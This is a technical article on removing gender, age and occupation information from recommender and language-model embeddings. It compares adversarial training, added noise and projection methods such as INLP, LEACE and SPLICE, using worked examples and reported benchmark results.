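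| FairGo, matrix factorisation | Last.fm-360K | RMSE: 0.711 → 0.710 | AUC: 0.551 → 0.543 | None (0.2% gain) |
| FairGo, graph model | Last.fm-360K | RMSE: 0.703 → 0.707 | AUC: 0.570 → 0.535 | 0.5% |
| Adv-MultVAE | MovieLens-1M | NDCG@10: 0.621 → 0.593 | Balanced accuracy: 0.707 → 0.572 | 4.5% |
| Adv-MultVAE | Music (LFM-2b) | NDCG@10: 0.211 → 0.206 | Balanced accuracy: 0.717 → 0.609 | 2.4% |

The four losses on film data are all close to 5%, but this is partly a coincidence, because they are measured on different scales. Adding the same amount to all of a user's predicted ratings would change RMSE without changing the order of films in that user's list, so a 5% rise in RMSE may be a larger or smaller loss than a 5% fall in NDCG. The methods also removed different amounts of information. Adv-MultVAE eliminated about two thirds of the probe's advantage over chance on films and half on music.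 FairGo brought its probe almost to chance on films, but that probe was a linear classifier, which can miss information that a neural network would find. On Last.fm-360K there was little leakage to remove.

### How training loses accuracy it could have kept

Adv-MultVAE was less accurate than the ordinary MultVAE because it was taken from a later point in training. Ganhör and colleagues chose the ordinary model from the point where its NDCG peaked. They chose Adv-MultVAE from the point where its classifier did worst, usually near the end, when both models had begun to overfit. When they also took the ordinary model from the end, its NDCG@10 was 0.591 on films and 0.206 on music, not significantly different from Adv-MultVAE's 0.593 and 0.206. The adversarial step itself therefore had no measurable effect on accuracy. Users would still notice the loss, because an operator would normally stop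 training the ordinary model at its peak. Removing the information faster might avoid this loss.

Training can also become unstable. In Resheff and colleagues' largest embeddings, λ = 1 raised the probe's accuracy to 86% for gender, and from 45% to 70% for age. They suspected the learning rate was too high. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* also reports that gender leakage rose again at very high λ. In Feng and colleagues' worst reported case, on Last.fm-360K with a neural backbone, adversarial training raised the balanced accuracy for gender from 0.716 to 0.982 and also lowered NDCG@10 by about 4%.

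This could happen because the combined loss falls when the classifier is confidently wrong. If the embeddings change faster than the classifier can follow, Ana's first number might jump from −0.8 to 0.8 and Ben's from 0.9 to −0.9. The classifier would then be confidently wrong about both of them, but a new probe could identify both genders by learning the opposite rule.

A weak classifier causes a different problem, because training stops removing what the classifier can't find. On films, Adv-MultVAE's own classifier fell almost to chance, while a new probe still reached 0.572. Feng and colleagues tested adversarially trained MovieLens-1M embeddings with a probe that gives each user the label of the most similar users. The probe's balanced accuracy for age was 0.509 before removal and 0.694 after.

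A very confident classifier can stall training because its gradient is so small. If the classifier multiplied Ana's first number by −10, it would assign a 99.97% probability to her being a woman, and the gradient would be 0.003 instead of 0.336. Raising λ to compensate risks a very large update as soon as the classifier becomes less confident.

*FedAU2* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this balance for each user separately, reversing the gradient only when the classifier predicts that user's attribute correctly. In the example, the push on Ana would stop once her first number crossed zero. On MovieLens-1M, this rule gave higher accuracy (NDCG) than reversing the gradient for everyone throughout training, with similar leakage.

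The last danger is that every user ends up with the same embedding, which hides gender completely but gives everyone the same list. The recommendation loss prevents this. When Feng and colleagues removed it from their own method, RAID, the probe stayed at chance but NDCG@10 fell from 0.047 to 0.029. Adversarial training can also lose accuracy needlessly. On data from a short-video app, it cut NDCG@10 from 0.015 to 0.008 with one backbone and left the probe's balanced accuracy at 0.404, while RAID kept NDCG@10 at 0.013 and reduced the probe's balanced accuracy to 0.333.

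### Adding random noise instead

A simpler approach is to add random noise to the embeddings, which requires neither a classifier nor data on users' gender. But the noise affects every direction equally, including those unrelated to gender.

Suppose a system adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both of Ana's numbers. A probe that labels everyone with a negative first number a woman would be wrong about her only 5% of the time, but her top two films, the romance and the cartoon, would swap places 27% of the time. The gap between her scores for these films is small compared with her distance from the boundary between the genders, so noise far too weak to hide her gender already disrupts her ranking.

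Feng and colleagues report similar results. On Last.fm-360K with a graph backbone, noise cut NDCG@10 by 74%, from 0.057 to 0.015, but lowered the probe's balanced accuracy for gender only from 0.731 to 0.669.

Li, Fang and colleagues compared noise with their adversarial method in federated recommenders, where users' histories stay on their own devices. Across three datasets, three backbones and two attributes, noise reduced NDCG@10 by 20% on average, while adversarial training reduced it by 4.5%. Adversarial training also removed more of the attribute on average. On MovieLens-1M with a federated version of MultVAE, the probe's balanced accuracy in predicting gender fell from 0.720 to 0.667 with noise and to 0.554 with adversarial training.

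Researchers often take the noise from *differential privacy*, a technique for hiding whether any particular record was in the training data. Hiding a trait is a different goal, so the noise's poor results here do not show how well differential privacy does its intended job. More selective randomness may work better. Escobedo, Moscati and colleagues (2024), in *Making Alice Appear Like Bob*, randomly alter users' histories before training and report less leakage with accuracy similar to the original.

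### Do the early figures still hold?

Three papers from 2025 used adversarial training to remove gender information on MovieLens-1M, together covering eight combinations of study and backbone. In one of them, *Reproducibility Companion Paper*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reran their own earlier experiments. They reported leakage as AUC, while the other two papers reported it as balanced accuracy.

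| Study | Backbone | NDCG@10, before → after | Change | Leakage, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | 0.052 → 0.049 | −6% | 0.749 → 0.611 |
| Feng and colleagues | Neural | 0.054 → 0.047 | −13% | 0.749 → 0.518 |
| Feng and colleagues | Graph | 0.050 → 0.043 | −14% | 0.702 → 0.598 |
| Li, Zheng and colleagues | Neural | 0.424 → 0.425 | +0.3% | 0.833 → 0.544 |
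| Li, Zheng and colleagues | Graph | 0.403 → 0.405 | +0.3% | 0.808 → 0.763 |
| Li, Fang and colleagues | Federated, neural | 0.390 → 0.352 | −10% | 0.703 → 0.514 |
| Li, Fang and colleagues | Federated, MultVAE | 0.417 → 0.399 | −4% | 0.720 → 0.554 |
| Li, Fang and colleagues | Federated, personalised | 0.238 → 0.244 | +2% | 0.709 → 0.628 |

The early figure of about 5% is in the middle of this range but isn't a dependable estimate for a new system. Some of the spread comes from how the studies measured accuracy. Feng and colleagues ranked the hidden film against the whole catalogue and tuned each method for the least leakage. Li, Zheng and colleagues ranked it against only 99 randomly chosen films, which is a much easier task and could hide damage to the order of the best candidates.

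Adversarial training removes the attribute less reliably than early results suggested. With the graph backbone, Li, Zheng and colleagues lost no accuracy but removed little of the gender information. On MovieLens-100K, a smaller film dataset, their neural model lost 1% of NDCG@10, and the AUC for predicting gender rose from 0.731 to 0.774.

Federated training adds another leak because each device sends the classifier's gradients to a central server. Li, Fang and colleagues recovered gender from those gradients with up to 90% accuracy. Adding randomness inside the classifier reduced this to 58% with the same backbone, but more randomness made the classifier less effective at removing gender from the embeddings.

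Researchers still use gradient reversal. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) uses it and also gives the classifier data on whether the user interacted with the item, to try to preserve information about taste. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) reports that a different method reduced gender bias on MovieLens-1M and improved accuracy when the prompt didn't mention gender. The paper measured differences between groups rather than leakage, so a probe might still detect gender in that model.

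## Removing an attribute by projection

Projection starts from a trained recommender. Engineers find the direction in the embeddings that predicts the attribute and delete that direction. The edit is a single matrix multiplication, and it avoids balancing two networks against each other, which adversarial removal requires.

Researchers developed the main projection methods for language and have tested them mostly on word embeddings and language models, not recommenders. Vassøy and Langseth describe an exception, a 2019 study in which Islam and colleagues subtracted sensitive directions from the user embeddings of a neural recommender. Most of the results below measure how well a classifier can still predict someone's profession after gender is removed, so they are weak evidence about how much NDCG a film recommender would lose.

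### Deleting one direction

A linear probe multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form a vector *w*. If *w* has length 1, deleting its direction from an embedding *x* gives

P*x* = *x* − (*w*·*x*)*w*, where P = I − *ww*ᵀ

and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The weighted sum is then zero for everyone, so this probe can't tell anyone apart.

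Setting Ana's first number to zero was a projection with *w* = (1, 0). Real probes usually put weight on several numbers. Suppose women in the data also like cartoons slightly more than men do, and the probe learns *w* = (0.8, −0.6), with higher scores for men. Ana's score is (0.8 × −0.8) + (−0.6 × 0.5) = −0.94, and the projection moves her from (−0.8, 0.5) to (−0.05, −0.06). Ben moves from (0.9, 0.4) to (0.52, 0.69). Ana's predicted liking for the cartoon falls from 0.37 to −0.06, and Ben's rises from 0.45 to 0.67, because the deleted direction also held information about how much they like cartoons.

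All users now lie on a single line, with Ana at −0.08 and Ben at 0.86. If women still tend to be lower on this line than men, a new probe can learn to use that difference.

### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, deal with this by repeating the deletion. A probe's *null space* is the set of embeddings whose weighted sum is zero, and their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), works as follows:

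1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute.
2. Project every embedding onto the probe's null space.
3. Train a new probe on the projected embeddings, and project again.
4. Stop when no new probe beats labelling everyone as the largest group.

Each new probe learns from embeddings that no longer contain the earlier directions, so its own direction is at right angles to them. The projections therefore combine into

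P = I − *w*₁*w*₁ᵀ − *w*₂*w*₂ᵀ − … − *w*ₙ*w*ₙᵀ.

Each term in the formula removes one whole dimension, whether the probe was right 99% of the time or barely beat chance. This also removes any information about taste along that direction.

Each round of projection deletes more dimensions when the attribute has many categories, because the probe has a weight vector for each category. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) used INLP to remove 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the embeddings of the language model BERT. Twenty rounds deleted 360 dimensions, and a probe still predicted the part of speech better than always guessing the most common one. A recommender with 20 to 100 numbers per user has too few dimensions for this. For the 21 occupations in MovieLens-1M, a single round could delete up to 21 dimensions.

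Many of INLP's rounds may be unnecessary. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe word embeddings, which cut a linear probe's accuracy at distinguishing male-leaning and female-leaning words from 100% to 49.3%, about chance. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) later found that a single direction held all the linear information about binary gender in GloVe. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022), one well-chosen projection protected against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less.

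The extra deletions can reduce accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 probes to remove gender from BERT embeddings of 393,423 online biographies covering 28 professions. Accuracy at predicting the profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly roughly halved, from 0.184 to 0.095. When they removed gender from plain word counts instead, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1%, perhaps because word counts have far more dimensions, so deleting some loses less information.

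They also tested how the loss depends on the link between attribute and task. The task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the attribute was whether a tweet was in African American English or standard American English. They kept equal numbers of each sentiment and dialect but varied how strongly the two were correlated. The last column below gives the highest accuracy possible under exact demographic parity, calculated from Zhao and Gordon's bound, assuming the test tweets had the same mix.

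| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after INLP | Limit under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

At 80%, parity alone would account for most of the accuracy loss. At 70%, it would account for only 0.01 of the 0.15 loss. The wording of the tweets had also been enough for an accuracy of 0.75 when dialect did not help predict sentiment, so much of the loss at 70% looks avoidable.

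### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues proved that linear probes do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average embedding. "Better" means a lower training loss, and the result holds for any convex loss, which includes the standard ones. To block linear probes, a projection therefore has to delete the differences between the groups' average embeddings.

A linear probe's average score for women equals its score for the women's average embedding. If the loss is convex, variation in individual scores around that average cannot reduce the average loss. The probe's loss is therefore at least as high as it would be if every woman had the women's average embedding and every man had the men's. If the two averages are equal, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than one that gives everyone the same score.

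Removing gender therefore requires deleting only one direction, the difference between the two groups' averages. In general, the number of dimensions deleted is at most one less than the number of groups, so removing seven age bands deletes up to six dimensions and removing 21 occupations deletes up to 20. In the part-of-speech experiment, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while INLP deleted 360.

When a recommender scores films with a dot product, matching the average embeddings of women and men also gives every film the same average score in both groups, apart from any separate offsets for each user.

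The deleted direction still leaves a choice about where each user ends up. An *orthogonal* projection moves users straight along the direction at right angles to what remains, while an *oblique* projection moves them onto a tilted line. Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference with an embedding of two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 and has nothing to do with the attribute. The second is the first plus the attribute, which is also 1 or −1. If the first number represents liking for cartoons and the attribute is 1 for women, there are four equally common users:

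| User | Original | Orthogonal | Oblique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who likes cartoons | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Man who likes cartoons | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Woman who doesn't | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Man who doesn't | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both projections erase gender completely, because women and men with the same taste get the same embedding. The orthogonal projection sets the second number to zero. The squared changes for the four users are 4, 0, 0 and 4, which average 2. The oblique projection replaces the second number with a copy of the first, which is the best guess about it that doesn't use gender. The squared change is then 1 for every user, half the orthogonal projection's average.

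The difference between the orthogonal and oblique projections matters if the recommender keeps its old film vectors. A film with the vector (0, 1) originally scores 2, 0, 0 and −2 for these four users. After the orthogonal projection it scores 0 for everyone, whereas after the oblique projection it scores 1 for both cartoon fans and −1 for the other two users.

INLP could do worse than either. The second number minus the first gives gender exactly, so if the probe learns this rule, INLP deletes the direction (−1, 1). This moves the women to (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) and the men to (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). A cut-off at 1 still labels three of the four correctly, so hiding gender from every linear probe would take a second round, which would move everyone to (0, 0).

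LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, finds the oblique projection with the smallest average squared change:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − W⁺QW(*x* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the average embedding. W *whitens* the data, which means that it rescales them until every direction has the same variance and no two directions correlate. Q keeps only the part that correlates with the attribute after whitening, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original embedding. In the example, this amounts to estimating gender as the second number minus the first, then subtracting the estimate from the second number.

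On the biographies, LEACE reduced a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender to chance, while profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the edited embeddings raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but also increased the gap to 0.158. A retrained classifier can widen the gap even when a linear probe can't recover gender, because equal average embeddings for men and women don't guarantee equal recognition rates.

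Belrose and colleagues also removed part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models without retraining them. For LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. SAL, an orthogonal method that also stops every linear probe but makes a larger edit, raised it to 3.24. Deleting random directions had no measurable effect. However, LEACE is an oblique projection, which can lengthen embeddings. In some layers the embeddings grew so long that the model failed, so the researchers had to blend LEACE with the orthogonal projection.

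### Protecting the link to the task

LEACE makes the smallest change to the embedding without considering which parts of it matter for recommendations. Holstege and colleagues add that consideration in a method called SPLICE. Their projection P must satisfy two constraints:

PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy.

Σ_xz is the covariance between the embedding and the sensitive attribute, and Σ_xy is its covariance with the task label, such as whether a user likes cartoons. SPLICE is the projection that reduces Σ_xz to zero, which blocks every linear probe for the attribute, and leaves Σ_xy unchanged, while changing the embeddings as little as possible on average.

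In the earlier example LEACE already meets both constraints, because liking cartoons is unrelated to gender. Suppose instead that 80% of women and 20% of men like cartoons:

| User | Share of all users | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who likes cartoons | 40% | (1, 2) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.6, 1.0) |
| Man who likes cartoons | 10% | (1, 0) | (1.6, 1.6) | (2.5, 4.0) |
| Woman who doesn't | 10% | (−1, 0) | (−1.6, −1.6) | (−2.5, −4.0) |
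| Man who doesn't | 40% | (−1, −2) | (−0.4, −0.4) | (−0.6, −1.0) |

SPLICE's numbers are about 1.6 and 2.5 times LEACE's. The extra constraint amplifies the surviving taste signal without restoring any information, so that weights from before the removal respond to it as strongly on average as they did to the original.

If engineers refit the last layer with no penalty on large weights, the new weights can supply the multipliers, so the constraint makes no difference. SPLICE can help when there is a penalty, or when nobody retrains the last layer, as is common with large language models. But the amplification also moves the man who likes cartoons from (1, 0) to (2.5, 4.0). Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method can distort embeddings because it prioritizes preserving the covariance over keeping the change small.

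For their classification tests, the researchers retrained the last layer with a penalty. One task was to recognise professors' biographies after removing information about gender, and another was to recognise toxic comments after removing information about the language they were written in. The researchers strengthened the link between task and attribute in the training data, then tested on data without that link. The stronger the link, the larger SPLICE's accuracy advantage over LEACE and SAL, both overall and for the combination of task and attribute with the lowest accuracy. When 90% of the training biographies were of male professors or female non-professors, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared covariance with the task and SAL kept 0.1%. As the theory predicts, the differences in accuracy disappeared as the researchers weakened the penalty.

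Another test used three Llama language models without changing their last layer. Each prompt began with a profession, as in "The plumber wanted that", and the researchers measured the odds that the next word would be "he" instead of "she". Every profession had a stereotype score, high for plumber and low for nurse, and a factual score, high for waiter and low for waitress. The goal was to remove the stereotype's influence on the odds and keep the factual influence. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" are multiplied when a score rises by one, so 1 means no influence.

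| Model | Stereotype, before → SPLICE | Fact, before | Fact, SAL | Fact, LEACE | Fact, SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 → 0.79 | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 → 0.81 | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 → 0.82 | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three methods nearly eliminated the influence of the stereotype, and SPLICE kept the most factual influence. But with SPLICE, the multiplier for factual influence rose by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and fell by 29% in Llama 3, so preserving the covariance does not guarantee that a model will behave the same way.

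SPLICE's advantage over LEACE nearly disappeared on the full set of 28 professions. Without retraining, accuracy was 81.3% before removal, 81.1% with either SPLICE or LEACE, and 78.4% with SAL. After retraining, the three methods' accuracies were statistically indistinguishable. Holstege and colleagues suspect that gender is less closely tied to the 28 professions than it is to "professor" in the datasets they constructed. They have no theory that predicts when SPLICE should beat LEACE.

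A recommender has too many possible targets for SPLICE to protect them all, a problem that these tests mostly avoid. A catalogue has thousands of films, and their covariances with a 50-number embedding will normally span all 50 dimensions. Preserving every covariance would leave the embedding unchanged, so gender could not be removed. Engineers would have to choose a few targets, such as liking for the main genres. In a related test with 40 professions as targets, SPLICE did worse as the researchers applied it to more layers, and they suggest the number of targets as a possible cause.

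### What a linear projection leaves behind

In the last cartoon example, LEACE makes each user's two numbers equal: 0.4 or −1.6 for women and −0.4 or 1.6 for men. Both groups average zero, so a standard linear probe does no better than guessing. But each value occurs in only one gender, so anyone who knows which values belong to which group can identify every user's gender. Even the simple rule "positive means woman" is right for 80% of users. Standard training doesn't find this rule because a few users with extreme values cancel out the rest.

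Non-linear probes can also recover a removed attribute from real embeddings. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP on GloVe embeddings, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A non-linear support vector machine did no better than chance on the same embeddings, so one probe's failure is weak evidence that the attribute is gone. On the embeddings from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, both kinds of probe exceeded 90%. That paper advises passing such embeddings only to linear classifiers, which would rule out backbones with neural layers after the user embedding.

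Dot-product recommenders aren't entirely safe either, because choosing the top of a list is not a linear operation. If a film's score for each user equals that user's number in the example, and the system shows the film to every user for whom the score is above 1, only men see it, even though the average score is zero for both genders.

Linear projection loses so little accuracy partly because it leaves this information in place. LEACE's four values reveal taste completely, along with gender. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, perfect removal could keep at most 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 bits of the 1 bit about who likes cartoons.

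*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) searches for an orthogonal projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, not just their averages. Engineers choose how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer makes the attribute easier to hide but loses more of the other information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) instead trains a neural probe and uses its gradient to choose a separate direction to remove from each embedding, which avoids deleting the same dimension from all embeddings in each round.

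### Random Fourier features

Another option is to give a linear probe extra features in which curved patterns become straight. Random Fourier features do this with cosines:

φ(*x*) = √(2/D) cos(Ω*x* + *b*).

Each of the D features is the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the embedding's entries plus a random offset. Ω holds the weights and *b* holds the offsets. The dot product of two users' features approximates a *Gaussian kernel*, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows.

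In the cartoon example, one such feature might be cos(3*t* + 4.71), where *t* is the user's number after LEACE. Without its constant factor, this feature equals 0.93 or 1.00 for women and −0.93 or −1.00 for men. A linear probe would predict gender from it easily, and INLP or LEACE could then remove the gender information from the expanded set.

Getting back to an embedding that the recommender can use is difficult. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (Cui, Wang and Ning, 2026) fits INLP on 4,096 random features plus the original embedding, but keeps only the part of the projector that acts on the original embedding, so the edit is still linear. In the example, a linear edit can only rescale *t*, and gender remains readable unless the multiplier is zero.

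Keeping all the expanded features would not protect the attribute from every probe. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that linear erasure in an expanded space stops only probes that are linear in that space. A non-linear probe can exploit what remains, just as it can in the original embedding. Belrose and colleagues note that, in earlier studies, erasure fitted with one kernel did not transfer well to other kernels.

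Akbari and colleagues therefore train a non-linear encoder in stages, reducing a measure of any smooth dependence on the attribute while keeping the embedding informative about the task. In their tests on language models, this method kept more task accuracy than earlier ones at every level of erasure. More capable models, whose embeddings separate the attribute from the task more cleanly, lost less accuracy. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the guarantees of existing non-linear methods as still limited. It proposes learning an embedding that is independent of the attribute but still lets a decoder rebuild the original when the attribute is added back.

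## Why removing attributes separately compounds the loss

An operator may have to hide users' gender, age and occupation at the same time. The simplest approach is to fit an existing single-attribute removal method to each, then apply the removals one after another or average their results. Cui and colleagues write that stacking projections in this way "will rapidly reduce the performance of the model", but they did not test this. The geometry of two attributes shows when they would be right, and also that separate removal can leave the attributes readable.

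### Two small losses can make a large one

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first for war films versus romances and the second for cartoons. Men and older users both watch more war films. Men also watch slightly more cartoons than women do, while older users watch slightly fewer than younger ones. Linear probes for the two attributes might then compute

gender score = 0.98 × first number + 0.17 × second number,

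age score = 0.98 × first number − 0.17 × second number.

Drawn as arrows, the gender direction points 10 degrees above the horizontal, the age direction points 10 degrees below it, and liking for cartoons points straight up. Deleting a direction removes cos² *d* of a taste's squared length, where *d* is the angle between the deleted direction and the taste. If embeddings vary equally in all directions, a refitted linear model can no longer predict that same share of the variation in the taste.

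Deleting the gender direction removes cos² 80°, or 3%, of the cartoon taste. Deleting only the age direction also removes 3%, but deleting both removes all of it. The difference between a user's gender and age scores is 0.35 times the second number, which measures cartoon taste. Deleting both directions makes both scores zero for every user, so the second number must be zero too.

| Taste | Gender deleted | Age deleted | Sum of the two | Both deleted |
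|---|---|---|---|---|
| War films (0°) | 97% | 97% | 194% | 100% |
| Halfway between (45°) | 67% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Cartoons (90°) | 3% | 3% | 6% | 100% |

For war films, the joint loss is far below the sum, because deleting either direction already destroys nearly all of that taste. In general,

joint loss − sum of separate losses = (*q*² − *p*²) cos *t*.

Here *t* is the angle between the gender and age directions, *p*² is the share of the taste's squared length along the line midway between them, and *q*² is the share perpendicular to that line in the plane of the two directions. When gender and age are at right angles, cos *t* is zero and the losses add. Compounding is worst when the two attributes have nearly the same direction in the embedding and a taste depends on the small difference between them.

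Real embeddings have more than two dimensions, and deleting gender and age leaves any part of a taste outside their plane intact. If only a tenth of the cartoon taste's squared length lay in that plane, deleting either attribute alone would remove 0.3% of the squared length, and deleting both would remove 10%.

Fitting the two projections together would not avoid this loss. *LEACE* implies that blocking linear probes for both attributes requires deleting both covariance directions, however engineers find them. But engineers who test each removal separately would measure a 3% loss each time and reasonably expect a total of about 6%.

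Removing several attributes also deletes dimensions quickly. One round of INLP for each of gender, age and occupation could delete 29 of an embedding's 50 dimensions. A taste pointing in a random direction would then lose 58% of its squared length on average.

### Projections fitted separately do not finish the job

Suppose engineers fit a gender projection and an age projection on the original embeddings, then apply them in that order. Let each attribute's covariance with the embedding be a vector of length 1, with an angle *t* between the two vectors.

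Deleting the gender direction shortens the age arrow to sin *t* and turns it until it is at right angles to gender. The age projection still deletes the original age direction, which the arrow no longer follows. The age covariance left at the end is

sin *t* × cos *t* = ½ sin 2*t*.

When the two directions are 20 degrees apart, the gender projection reduces the age covariance from 1 to 0.342, and the age projection then reduces it only to 0.321. The remaining covariance is largest at 45 degrees, where it is 0.5, and is zero only if the directions are parallel or at right angles. Gender's covariance stays at zero throughout, so only the attribute removed last leaks.

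The small drop from 0.342 to 0.321 does not prevent a good probe from predicting age just as well as before. After the gender projection, all users in this two-number example lie on one line. The age projection moves them to another line and brings them 6% closer together, but users who differed before still differ, so the probe only needs slightly larger weights. The same holds in more dimensions, where the age projection deletes no further dimension unless the two directions are exactly at right angles.

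Alternating between the same two projections shrinks the age covariance by 6% each time, so it would take 57 projections after the first to bring it below 0.01. If engineers instead refit the age direction after removing gender, they find its new direction and can delete it in one step. The covariance with gender stays at zero, because a linear map can't create a covariance from zero. But refitting deletes the second dimension, along with any taste that depended on it.

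In *Is Probing All You Need?*, Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023) compared two ways of extending INLP to many properties. They removed grammatical properties such as tense, number and person from the word embeddings of language models in three languages. In one version, they refitted the probes after removing each property. In the other, they fitted a projection for each property on the original embeddings, then multiplied the projections together.

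Two tests measured what remained. The first used a linear probe to predict the grammatical properties, scored by F1, which combines how often the probe's labels are right with the share of true cases it finds. The second compared embeddings to pick the odd one out from sets of four words, such as "walked", "hiked", "strolling" and "bumped", where "bumped" differs from the rest in meaning and "strolling" in grammatical form.

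| | English | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe's F1 for grammar** | | | |
| Before removal | 92.8 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| Refitted after each property | 46.4 | 50.3 | 61.9 |
| Fitted separately | 64.2 | 76.9 | 79.6 |
| Random guessing | 37.5 | 33.9 | 40.3 |
| **Odd word in meaning picked** | | | |
| Before removal | 77.5% | 70.9% | 74.4% |
| Refitted after each property | 41.1% | 44.8% | 49.6% |
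| Fitted separately | 88.7% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

Separate fitting preserved the meaning but left much of the grammar readable, while refitting removed more of the grammar but badly damaged the meaning. Levy and colleagues prefer separate fitting, partly because the word with a different grammatical form then stood out in only 3.6% of the English sets, down from 9.4% before removal. The likely explanation is that separately fitted projections shrink the grammatical signals, so these count for less when comparing words. A probe can magnify them again, so shrinking the signal is not enough to hide gender from every probe.

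The order of the projections could also matter, since matrix products generally depend on order. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) removed demographic attributes from multilingual embeddings with a sequence of projections, recomputing the covariance before each one. The results were similar whether the sequence started with all languages pooled or with single languages. The sequence ran over groups of languages rather than attributes, but the geometry suggests that order also matters little for gender and age if engineers refit before each projection, because both orders then delete the same plane.

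### Averaging brings each attribute back

Engineers can also make a separate cleaned copy of the embedding for each attribute and average the copies. Vassøy and Langseth describe a recommender that does this with one trained filter per attribute. They also describe the alternative of training a filter for every combination of attributes, which would take seven filters for three attributes and 1,023 for ten. *Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment* (2024) describes the computation needed to train for every combination as unacceptable.

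Averaging the copies can leave both attributes in the embedding. Suppose Ana's embedding is (−0.8, 0.5), where the first number carries only gender and the second carries only age. The copy without gender is (0, 0.5), the copy without age is (−0.8, 0), and their average is (−0.4, 0.25), which is half her original embedding. The dot products still rank the films in the same order, and a probe can still predict both attributes.

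Each copy lacks one attribute but still holds the others, so averaging the copies brings back part of each attribute. With *k* attributes at right angles, the average keeps (*k* − 1)/*k* of each one's covariance, which is two thirds for three attributes. With two attributes at an angle *t*, it keeps ½ sin *t* of each one's covariance, which is only 0.17 at 20 degrees, but a probe with large enough weights can still recover everything unless the two directions coincide. Weighting the copies differently hides one attribute better but exposes the other more.

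This applies to linear projections, and other removal methods may mix better. *LEGO* combines copies cleaned by a non-linear method, with weights chosen to minimise leakage. On MovieLens-1M with a graph backbone, a probe predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of 71.3% before removal, 51.2% from the copy cleaned of gender and 70.7% from the copy cleaned of occupation. From the mixture of the two it reached 55.1%, so mixing restored about a fifth of the gender signal that cleaning had removed. For occupation, balanced accuracy was 11.4% before removal, 4.7% from the copy cleaned of occupation and 5.8% from the mixture.

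### Adversaries can push in opposite directions

In adversarial removal, engineers can train one classifier per attribute and reverse all of their gradients at once. For gender and age, the recommender then minimises

L = L_rec − λ_gender × L_gender − λ_age × L_age.

In the earlier example with only a gender classifier, the combined gradient for Ana's first number was −0.051 at λ = 1, so training moved the number towards zero. If we add an age classifier that multiplies the same number by 1, because older users watch more war films, it gives Ana a 31% chance of being older.

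If Ana is older, the gradient of the age classifier's error is (0.310 − 1) × 1 = −0.690. After reversal, the combined gradient is −0.051 + 0.690 = 0.639, so training makes her first number more negative. This increases the age classifier's error but also makes her gender easier to predict. If Ana is younger, the age gradient is 0.310 and the combined gradient is −0.361, so hiding age and hiding gender both move her first number towards zero. The conflict affects older women and younger men, for whom hiding age and hiding gender move the number in opposite directions.

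According to *LEGO*, AdvXMultVAE, an extension of Adv-MultVAE to more than one attribute, removes several attributes incompletely because of potential conflicts of this kind. If such conflicts were the main problem, adding an age classifier should make gender harder to remove. The original AdvXMultVAE experiments allow a rough check of this.

### Hiding gender and age in one recommender

*Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* introduced AdvXMultVAE in 2024. It attaches a gender classifier and an age predictor to MultVAE and sums their training losses. Because both train at the same time, the experiment tests how the accuracy losses from hiding two attributes combine, but not the effect of removing the attributes separately.

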